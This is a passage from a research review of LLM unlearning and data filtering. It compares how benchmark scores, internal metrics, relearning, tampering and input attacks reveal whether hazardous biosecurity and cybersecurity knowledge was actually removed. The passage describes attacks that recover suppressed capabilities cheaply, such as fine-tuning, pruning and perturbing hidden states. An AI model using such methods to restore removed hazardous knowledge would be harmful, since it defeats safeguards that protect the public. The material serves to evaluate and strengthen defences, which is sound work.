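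$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

Much of what the two versions share, such as their grammar, cancels out, leaving roughly what the name contributes. The hypothesis is that a model that knows the subject shifts in a similar direction for every question about it, while a model that doesn't know it shifts in scattered directions.

To measure the scatter, they stack the vectors into a matrix $Z$ and compute

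$$S_2 = -\log_2 \operatorname{tr}(K^2), \qquad K = \frac{Z Z^\top}{\operatorname{tr}(Z Z^\top)}.$$

If all the vectors are identical, $S_2$ is 0. If 100 vectors of equal length are all at right angles to each other, $S_2$ is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6. The quantity $2^{S_2}$ can be read as the effective number of directions the vectors occupy.

Nobody can be sure what a model doesn't know about a real subject, so Peleg and colleagues used *TOFU*'s invented authors for comparison. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about the invented authors. No model answered any of the questions about the invented authors correctly. In all ten models, $S_2$ was lower for Harry Potter. The average gap was 0.8, so the vectors for the invented authors occupied about 1.7 times as many effective directions.

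Some of that gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. *TOFU* has 20 questions per author, so 100 questions cover at least five people, whose different names should shift a hidden state in different directions. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world. The researchers got the same result with Star Wars, but that is also a single fictional world. They also prove that high $S_2$ forces the vectors apart and that, under an extra assumption, low $S_2$ forces them together. These theorems connect two measures of scatter, but experiments are still needed to test whether scatter tracks knowledge.

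The measure's value for unlearning depends on whether it predicts how much knowledge an attacker can recover. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried four attacks on the results. Across about 45 unlearned models, attacks that put worked examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scattered representations. The rank correlation was −0.51, so scatter accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in rank. But the direction of the relationship depended on the attack, so the same reading could suggest good protection against one attack and poor protection against another. RMU raises a further problem because it scrambles hidden states, and a model can then appear by this measure, as it did in the probe results, to lack knowledge that is still in its weights.

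### Facts planted in known weights

A direct test of removal would check whether unlearning changed the weights that store the knowledge. Some unlearning methods try to locate those weights and edit only them, but it is hard to check whether they have found the right ones. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one method of locating stored facts to grade another shows only whether the two methods agree.

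They avoided this by choosing which weights would store the facts before the model learned them. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. They then continued the original training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The models' general ability hardly declined.

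Three of the groups were to be forgotten and three retained, so the right weights to edit made up 15% of the eligible ones, and random edits to eligible weights would hit them 15% of the time. Boglioni and colleagues report that current unlearning methods did well on output tests but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and that attacks recovered the supposedly forgotten details. When the researchers specified which weights to edit, a simple gradient-based method erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

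Imprecision alone doesn't prove that the facts survived, since a method that changes every weight also changes the ones that store them. The evidence that they survived comes from the attacks. But the design also lets us infer something that no output test can show, which is that the facts are still stored in the planted weights if unlearning leaves those weights unchanged, however low the score and however many attacks fail.

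The success of the well-informed method suggests that removal is possible in a trained model and that the obstacle is finding the knowledge. But the method depended on an unusual arrangement, in which text about the people to be forgotten and text about the people to be retained had trained different weights. Ordinary training doesn't separate knowledge this way. The neuron that helps Llama produce the name of a password cracker also helps it produce the name of a Gospel's author, so deleting its contribution to the first answer could damage the second.

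## Do lower scores predict harder recovery? Comparisons across methods

Developers usually choose an unlearning method by its score, so they need to know whether the method with the lowest score also leaves the least capability for attackers to recover. The direct test is to rank many unlearned models on the standard benchmark, apply the same stronger elicitation to all of them, and rank them again. If the monotone-elicitation assumption holds, the two rankings agree.

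### One relearning test for eleven models

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve unlearning methods to four open models. They then gave each model unlearned on WMDP the same amount of fine-tuning on a small sample of the forget set. The table shows eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of figures show mean accuracy across biosecurity and cybersecurity, in percent, and the last shows accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before relearning. The original model scored 57.0% on the hazardous subjects and 65.7% on the unrelated ones.

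| Method | Hazardous, before relearning | Hazardous, after relearning | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoKU | 23.5 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.6 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| RMU | 29.4 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| SimNPO | 38.8 | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| NPO | 40.2 | 56.2 | 62.9 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| Obliviate | 56.7 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
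| ATU | 56.9 | 57.2 | 65.7 |
| RSV | 57.3 | 57.1 | 65.7 |

Five methods, including Adaptive-RMU and DPO, lowered the hazardous score and left the model working. Their scores spanned 25 points before relearning. After a short fine-tuning run, they were all within 1.5 points of each other and within a point of the original model's score, so the standard score was almost no help in predicting the score after relearning.

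The order changed as well. Adaptive-RMU and RMU started below SimNPO and NPO and finished slightly above them. Gaps of less than a point could easily be chance, but RMU and NPO swapped places on three of the four models:

| Model | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 | 29.4 → 56.8 | 40.2 → 56.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.9 | 32.6 → 50.7 | 33.9 → 49.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | 54.6 | 26.5 → 54.2 | 41.8 → 50.9 |

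On Zephyr, RMU scored 15 points lower than NPO before relearning and 3 points higher after it. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, provides no evidence either way because neither method lowered its score.

New learning could explain some of the rise, because the relearning text came from the forget set, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. RMU had also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on harmless biology and virology questions from 77.5% to 60.0%, and relearning returned it to 77.5%. Accuracy on computer security questions fell from 75% to 50%, then returned to 75%. Although these figures rest on few questions, they are better explained by fine-tuning having removed a suppression that had spread to neighbouring subjects, because a small sample of hazardous text is unlikely to teach much college biology.

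The results for DPO, which trains a model to prefer other answers to the unwanted ones, also show that a large change in the training objective can produce only a small drop in the benchmark score. DPO made each token of the hazardous text less probable by a factor of about $10^{31}$ on average, but the model still answered 64.1% of the biosecurity questions correctly, down from 69.8%.

### What a low recovery can mean

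DPO lowered the score by only 5.3 points, and the score then rose by 5.9, recovering the whole loss. Adaptive-RMU's score rose by 30.2 points, so reporting only the rise would make DPO look about five times as robust.

A model regains little if unlearning removed the knowledge, but also if unlearning took none away or damaged the model so badly that it can't answer questions about anything. ATU, Obliviate and RSV took no knowledge away from this model, while gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU damaged it that badly. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference each answered 314 biosecurity and 528 cybersecurity questions correctly, exactly as many as if both had given the same letter every time.

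A tester therefore has to interpret the recovery together with the starting score and the model's general ability. Removal would look like a low starting score, intact general ability and a low score after relearning, and none of the eleven models has all three.

Even these checks reveal little about a model that has collapsed. Zephyr models unlearned with gradient ascent and with gradient difference had the same scores on both hazardous subjects (24.7% and 24.3%) and nearly the same scores on unrelated ones (26.3% and 25.6%). Relearning then raised the hazardous average by 16.5 points for the gradient-ascent model and by 0.3 points for the gradient-difference model. The gradient-ascent model evidently still held much of what it could no longer express, but its scores before relearning had not distinguished it from the gradient-difference model.

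To adjust for the starting point, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) divides the rise in score by the gap between the unlearned model's score and the original's. Tan and colleagues made a similar adjustment for password-locked models. With the accuracies above, the ratio is between 95% and 111% for all five working methods, so DPO's apparent advantage disappears. The ratio is not meaningful for ATU because the denominator is close to zero.

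Xiao and colleagues also warn that rises in accuracy are hard to compare when models start from different accuracies. They saved versions of each model throughout unlearning, with and without their MCU method, and compared versions with almost identical accuracy on the forgotten material. The versions with MCU still scored lower after relearning, on both sets of questions, so different starting scores don't explain MCU's advantage.

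Low recovery may also mean that the attack was too weak. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single, modest amount of training and make claims only about how the models compare at that level. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some well-known unlearning methods slowed relearning only when the learning rate was small. With a wide enough search over learning rates, none of the methods tested prevented relearning.

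### An internal measure that predicts recovery

Since relearning tests take time and can mislead, an internal measurement that predicted their outcome would be useful. Ataee and Triantafillou propose one based on Fisher information, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. For each weight $\theta_i$ and a collection of texts $C$, they compute

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

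the average squared slope of the loss. A large value means that a small change to that weight would noticeably alter how well the model predicts those texts. They collect the values for all the weights they examine into one long list, and measure how far unlearning has shifted it:

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta) \rVert} \times 100\%,$$

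where $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning.

They calculate this shift for hazardous text, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia articles. RMU on Llama-3.1-8B produced shifts of 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%, so it also affected nearby biology and computing text but barely affected general text. Gradient ascent produced shifts of 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%. When the shift on Wikipedia is large, any resistance to relearning may just reflect general damage to the model.

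Across the eleven Llama models, the shift on hazardous text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy that relearning restored. The models whose sensitivity had changed most generally regained the most accuracy, so a larger internal change tended to indicate less thorough removal. Ataee and Triantafillou call a large shift "evidence of structural change, not proof that the underlying knowledge was removed".

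With eleven models, the correlation is also very uncertain, and much of it comes from the contrast between methods that had an effect and methods that had none. Among the five working methods that lowered the score, the rank correlation is about −0.3. On this test, the benchmark itself predicted recovery better, with a lower score predicting a larger recovery. Ranking the eight models that hadn't collapsed by how far their hazardous score fell gives exactly the same order as ranking them by recovery, because they all ended up close to the original score.

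Results on Qwen3-32B show another limit of the measure. NPO shifted the model's sensitivity to hazardous text by about 10%, more than it shifted Llama-3.1-8B's, but relearning added only 0.1 points because Qwen3-32B had never stopped answering.

### A comparison with a model that never knew

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on *TOFU*'s invented authors and included a model that had never been trained on those the other models were meant to forget. They measured extraction strength, roughly the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the beginning. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B, in percent, averaged over three sizes of forget set. For each of the last three columns, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the unlearned model on different material.

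| Model | Before | Retained material | Forgotten material | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 6.4 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| RMU | 5.4 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 75.5 |
| NPO | 8.2 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 28.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0 | 33.1 | 22.2 | 49.7 |
| Gradient difference | 19.5 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 55.3 |

RMU has the lowest score before relearning, lower than the model never trained on the authors, and by far the highest after fine-tuning on both kinds of material. New learning explains very little of this increase, because the same fine-tuning raised the score of the model never trained on the authors by only about 2 points. A tester who had tried the two kinds of material separately would have concluded that RMU was about as robust as NPO.

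The ranking of RMU and another method also reversed after fine-tuning in a test on real hazards. Chen and colleagues unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material from Qwen2.5-14B, which originally scored 58.3%. RMU lowered the score to 47.9%, and selective pruning, which deletes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, lowered it to 51.5%. After fine-tuning on retained material alone, the RMU model scored 55.2% and the pruned model scored 51.3%. Both gaps between the methods are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

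Chen and colleagues argue that resistance to recovery depends on which weights a method changes. Their predictor is high when the changes fall on weights that are more important for forgotten text than for retained text. Across 30 models that had not collapsed, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with recovery, compared with −0.36 for the total size of the weight change. They acknowledge that it separates pruning from ordinary training much better than it ranks the training methods. RMU has the highest value of the four methods in the table, which should mean the least recovery, but it recovered the most.

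Their own pruning method did resist relearning. Its strongest version scored 6.8 before relearning and 14.7 after fine-tuning on both kinds of material. But the pruning also made the model less useful in general, with a score of 0.50 against 0.66 for the model never trained on the forgotten authors.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Relearning is only one kind of elicitation, and a fair ranking might need several. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one public model, for 65 in total. They then ran eleven attacks on these models. Five changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model by pruning it, disturbing its internal states or fine-tuning it.

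The table shows the best checkpoint for each method. The first three numeric columns show percent accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and the last shows the quality of longer written answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Standard test | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
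| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |

ELM had the lowest standard score but the highest score after tampering, which matched the original model's. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.6. With so few methods, this could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a lower standard score means the capability is harder to recover.

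TAR resisted recovery best, but Che and colleagues give that result little weight because the model often couldn't write fluently. Gradient difference damaged fluency just as badly, yet the model's score still rose from 25% to 67%. As with Zephyr, a damaged model may or may not retain hidden knowledge.

Che and colleagues combined the loss of hazardous knowledge and the loss of general ability into a single unlearning score, where 1 means chance-level accuracy on hazardous questions and no loss of general ability. This is a sensible way to exclude broken models, but it does not predict resistance to tampering either. Representation rerouting, a circuit-breaking method, scored 0.96 and ELM scored 0.95, compared with 0.84 for RMU. Yet the best tampering attack recovered more hazardous knowledge from both than from RMU.

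If the results of one attack predicted the results of all the others, a tester could run just that one. Che and colleagues measured how much each of eleven attacks raised each model's score and found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not put the attacks on a common scale. Fine-tuning on biology papers raised scores far more than most prompts did, so a pattern confined to fine-tuning can account for much of the variation.

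In their other results, pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text and disturbing the internal states all tended to work best on the models that were also most vulnerable to input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers, the strongest elicitation method, did not follow the same pattern as the others, and its results often differed depending on whether it trained all the weights or a small add-on. Its effect was therefore the hardest to predict from weaker methods.

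Fine-tuning also gave a conservative estimate of what input attacks could extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning versions raised the score at least as much as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that it had kept secret from the researchers outside the institute, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a rough ceiling on what outsiders could extract with prompts. If the fine-tuning teaches the model something new, the estimate will err by being too high rather than too low.

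The ceiling that fine-tuning sets on input attacks is an observed pattern, and it failed on five models against the secret attack. It can also be much too high. For ELM, fine-tuning reached 71%, while the best input attack reached 38%, so a company that relied on the ceiling might reject a model that was adequate for monitored access. The ceiling does not limit attacks on an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune the model themselves.

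### Testing the metrics on models with known histories

So far the standard score has been accuracy or something close to it, and a better metric might preserve the order of models. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested twelve metrics for this purpose. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about some of *TOFU*'s invented authors, presented in various forms, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good metric should give the first group higher scores. Dorna and colleagues call this faithfulness and measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts outscores a randomly chosen model without them.

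They also tested the metrics on about 400 unlearned models. For relearning on the forget set, they compared the rise in a metric for the unlearned model with the rise for a model that never saw the facts:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise for the model that never knew}}{\text{rise for the unlearned model}},\; 1\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the unlearned model picked up the facts no faster than a newcomer would. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the untrained model rose by 1.9 points and RMU by 70, which would give $R \approx 0.03$. These are the results for four of the twelve metrics:

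| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Overlap with the reference wording | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

Of the twelve metrics, the truth ratio, which *TOFU* uses in its own statistical test, best distinguishes models that learned the facts from models that didn't. But none of the 60 models in that comparison had been through unlearning, so a lower truth ratio score is very good evidence of less knowledge only for ordinary models. Unlearned models that pass the same metric often relearn the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them could learn them.

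The paraphrase metric has the opposite profile, and its 0.98 is hard to interpret. Dorna and colleagues point out that a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but completely uninformative. They tested each metric only on models that scored as unlearned on that metric, so the figures in the last column come from different sets of models. They judge extraction strength the most reliable metric overall. But RMU went from the lowest extraction strength score to the highest in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so choosing a better metric doesn't make the assumption safe.

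Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on the invented authors. On their forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, gradient difference came first with 0.97. A model that had never been trained on those authors scored only 0.31, so the gradient difference score was far higher than ignorance alone would produce. They also ranked the methods on a combined measure of forgetting, general usefulness and whether outsiders could tell what the model had been trained on. SimNPO, which had a forgetting score of 0.32, came first on that measure, and gradient difference came last.

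## Models that were kept from learning the material

Dorna and colleagues could tell that a forgetting score of 0.97 was higher than ignorance alone would produce because they had a model that never saw the invented authors. For real hazards, researchers can build a similar comparison through data filtering, which means removing hazardous text from the training data and training a new model from scratch. A well-filtered model scores low because it never learned the material, so researchers can use it to see how a model without the knowledge responds to stronger elicitation. They can also measure how quickly a model learns the material when it has no hidden knowledge to recover, a figure that Deeb and Roger found missing from tests of relearning speed.

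### Filtering out text about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered version to reach about 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

Their filter has two steps. A keyword search checks every document for terms that a language model picked out of the research papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then screens the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous, using less than 1% as much compute as training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search flagged, or 8% to 9% of the total. Shilov, Cloud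 and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of the filtering at 44%, so more than half of the removed documents were not hazardous. General test scores held up despite the loss of this harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones to which they had applied circuit breaking, in some cases with extra training against attacks on the model's internal states. The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions. A developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the circuit-broken models knew less about the material, even though they had learned it and the filtered models had not.

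Shortcuts in the questions may explain part of this. A filtered model can use clues such as the length of the options, whereas circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing of the whole question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore assembled a subset of questions less open to shortcuts. They also used a format that hides the options from the model and compares the probabilities it gives to each answer text. In that format, the filtered models scored about as well as chance and slightly lower than the circuit-broken ones.

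When O'Brien and colleagues searched for disturbances to the filtered models' internal states that would produce right answers, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the disturbances brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model, with no filtered model for comparison, might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge of biology.

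Fine-tuning separated the two kinds of model much more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' WMDP scores. Both results are what one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

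The protection is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues present 305 million tokens as an amount of training that their models withstood. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same figure as the most training needed to restore the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little money. They think the real obstacle is getting good training text, because WMDP was expensive to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, but they add that nobody knows how good the text has to be.

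A filtered model can also use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who has the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the questions with the abstract. A high score with the abstract in the prompt doesn't show that the model learned the material in training, because the prompt supplies it. The score still matters for judging how dangerous the model is, since many models can now search the web.

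### What a model can learn from the text that remains

Even a strict filter leaves some relevant text behind. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but a few contained a stray French sentence, and the model learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

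They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The largest model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute after document filtering, and a seven-thousandth after token filtering. The document-filtered model had therefore probably learned much of its medical knowledge from passages inside documents that the filter let through.

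Filtering can also be incomplete. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by only a third, measured relative to random guessing. A filtered model is therefore a good example of an absent capability only to the extent that the filter worked.

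Other skills return because they are mostly made of general ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, suggest that a small model predicts specialised text mainly by using the general structure of language, which it can learn from any text, so removing the specialised documents has little effect on it. As models grow, more of their improvement on a subject comes from learning material specific to that subject, which a filtered model misses. This would explain why filtering had a larger effect on larger models in all three studies that varied model size (Rathi and Radford; Roland and colleagues; Maiwald and colleagues).

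O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove most of them. Propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests require no precise facts, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. The researchers suggest this may be why filtering toxic text has worked less well than filtering biology text.

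### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms, for a total of 4.8% of the entries.

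As intended, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The largest models also became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and for several others the researchers could not be confident that the models had become any worse at predicting the effects of mutations.

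Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought performance back to the level of the unfiltered models. These are the amounts of compute needed to restore the ability to fill in viral proteins, for the broadest filter. The last column compares them with the original training, using the common estimate of six operations per weight per token:

| Weights | Compute to recover (10¹⁸ operations) | Share of original training |
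|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% |

Recovery cost less than $80 in computing time even in the most expensive case. The filtered models had never been trained on the proteins, so cheap recovery doesn't by itself show that a capability was only suppressed. They had already learned a great deal about proteins in general, they are small, and most of the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

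They also fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed all along. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But most of this gain was a general benefit of fine-tuning, because the same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too. The figures imply that the unfiltered model's lead shrank from about 0.116 to 0.091, or by about a fifth.

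Evo 2 was trained on DNA from many forms of life, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Earlier tests of the model had no unfiltered version to compare with. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it with a set of tests called BioRiskEval. Fine-tuning on excluded viral sequences raised the average correlation between its predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, which approached the score of a protein model trained without such a filter.

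Wei and colleagues also tested how far the training carried over to viruses it did not include. After brief fine-tuning on some species, the model could predict the sequences of another species in the same genus about as well as it predicted material from its original training. Between genera, long fine-tuning reduced its uncertainty by about 20% in one case and not significantly in the other. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that removing a few viral families left performance on the others mostly intact. A model's skill seems to extend to close relatives of the viruses it has seen, but not much further.

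Linear probes on Evo 2's hidden states also predicted mutation effects, without any fine-tuning, about as well as the model trained without a filter. Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's representations may already contain dangerous information. But the probes were trained on 400 measured mutations from each of 14 experiments and tested on other mutations from the same experiments, so they could have learned directly which parts of those proteins tolerate change. The result shows that Evo 2 gives an attacker useful features to build on, but not that the model already encoded the mutations' effects before the probes were trained.

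### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering requires someone to label the dangerous text, and it produces a single model that nobody can use for legitimate work on the subject. Developers can instead let the model learn the material but steer the learning into weights that they can delete afterward.

Shilov and colleagues do this with selective gradient masking. They reserve a small share of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled as unwanted changes only those weights. When the model trains on text that is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

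They tested the method on a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They then measured how much biology text each version needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Version | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology articles removed | 325 | 85 million |
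| Filtered, related subjects removed too | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model had to be trained on the equivalent of two-thirds of that to catch up, which looks like learning the subject again. The RMU model needed less than a tenth.

A model trained with selective gradient masking needs 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability. Part of its resistance may come from being a slightly worse model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, its later progress matched that of the model with the weaker filter.

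The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes them too, an effect the researchers call absorption.

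Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects at once with GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They add a small module for each subject to every layer, so that the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the layer's input and output, $E_1$ is the general part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes the general part. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models.

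They score each version by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. These are ratios for topics that the model was supposed to lack, in an experiment with children's stories, before and after the same short fine-tuning:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.84 | 0.98 |

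Filtered models start at 0.78 because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires the same knowledge of English as predicting any other story. The unlearned model, unlike the filtered models, returns almost all the way to 1. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language in models with 800 million weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. Their attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject in these larger experiments, and they expect that more tokens would partly restore performance even in a filtered model.

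GRAM uses the same training compute as one ordinary model but makes the model somewhat larger. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions compared. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed more than filtering did, with compute ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 respectively. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model, and some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

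### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's answers

All these methods require a decision before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar resistance from a model that already has the knowledge. Their first experiment bears directly on whether a model's outputs can show that knowledge is gone.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions matched the English-only model's almost perfectly, on both Korean and English text. By the older standard for unlearning, which compares a model with one that never saw the data, the result was almost perfect. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster than the English-only one learned it. They also trained a third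 model from random weights to match the same predictions, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with addition and multiplication showed the same pattern.

So three models with nearly the same outputs relearned at very different speeds, and the fast one differed from the others in that its weights had once held the skill. Training a new model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues showed that it also works when the teacher is an unlearned model. The student is trained only on the teacher's predictions, so it cannot learn anything from the teacher that does not affect those predictions. In some cases the students relearned nearly as slowly as a filtered model.

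However, distillation depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. On the arithmetic task, it helped less after RMU, which had left more of the unwanted skill visible and done more damage to other skills. A teacher that systematically avoids right answers might also pass on information about them, because avoiding them consistently takes some knowledge of what they are. A score far below chance is evidence of knowledge for the same reason.

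Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a model again. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher $\alpha$ slows relearning, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a filtered model's resistance to relearning using 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, with labels for 0.01% of the training data.

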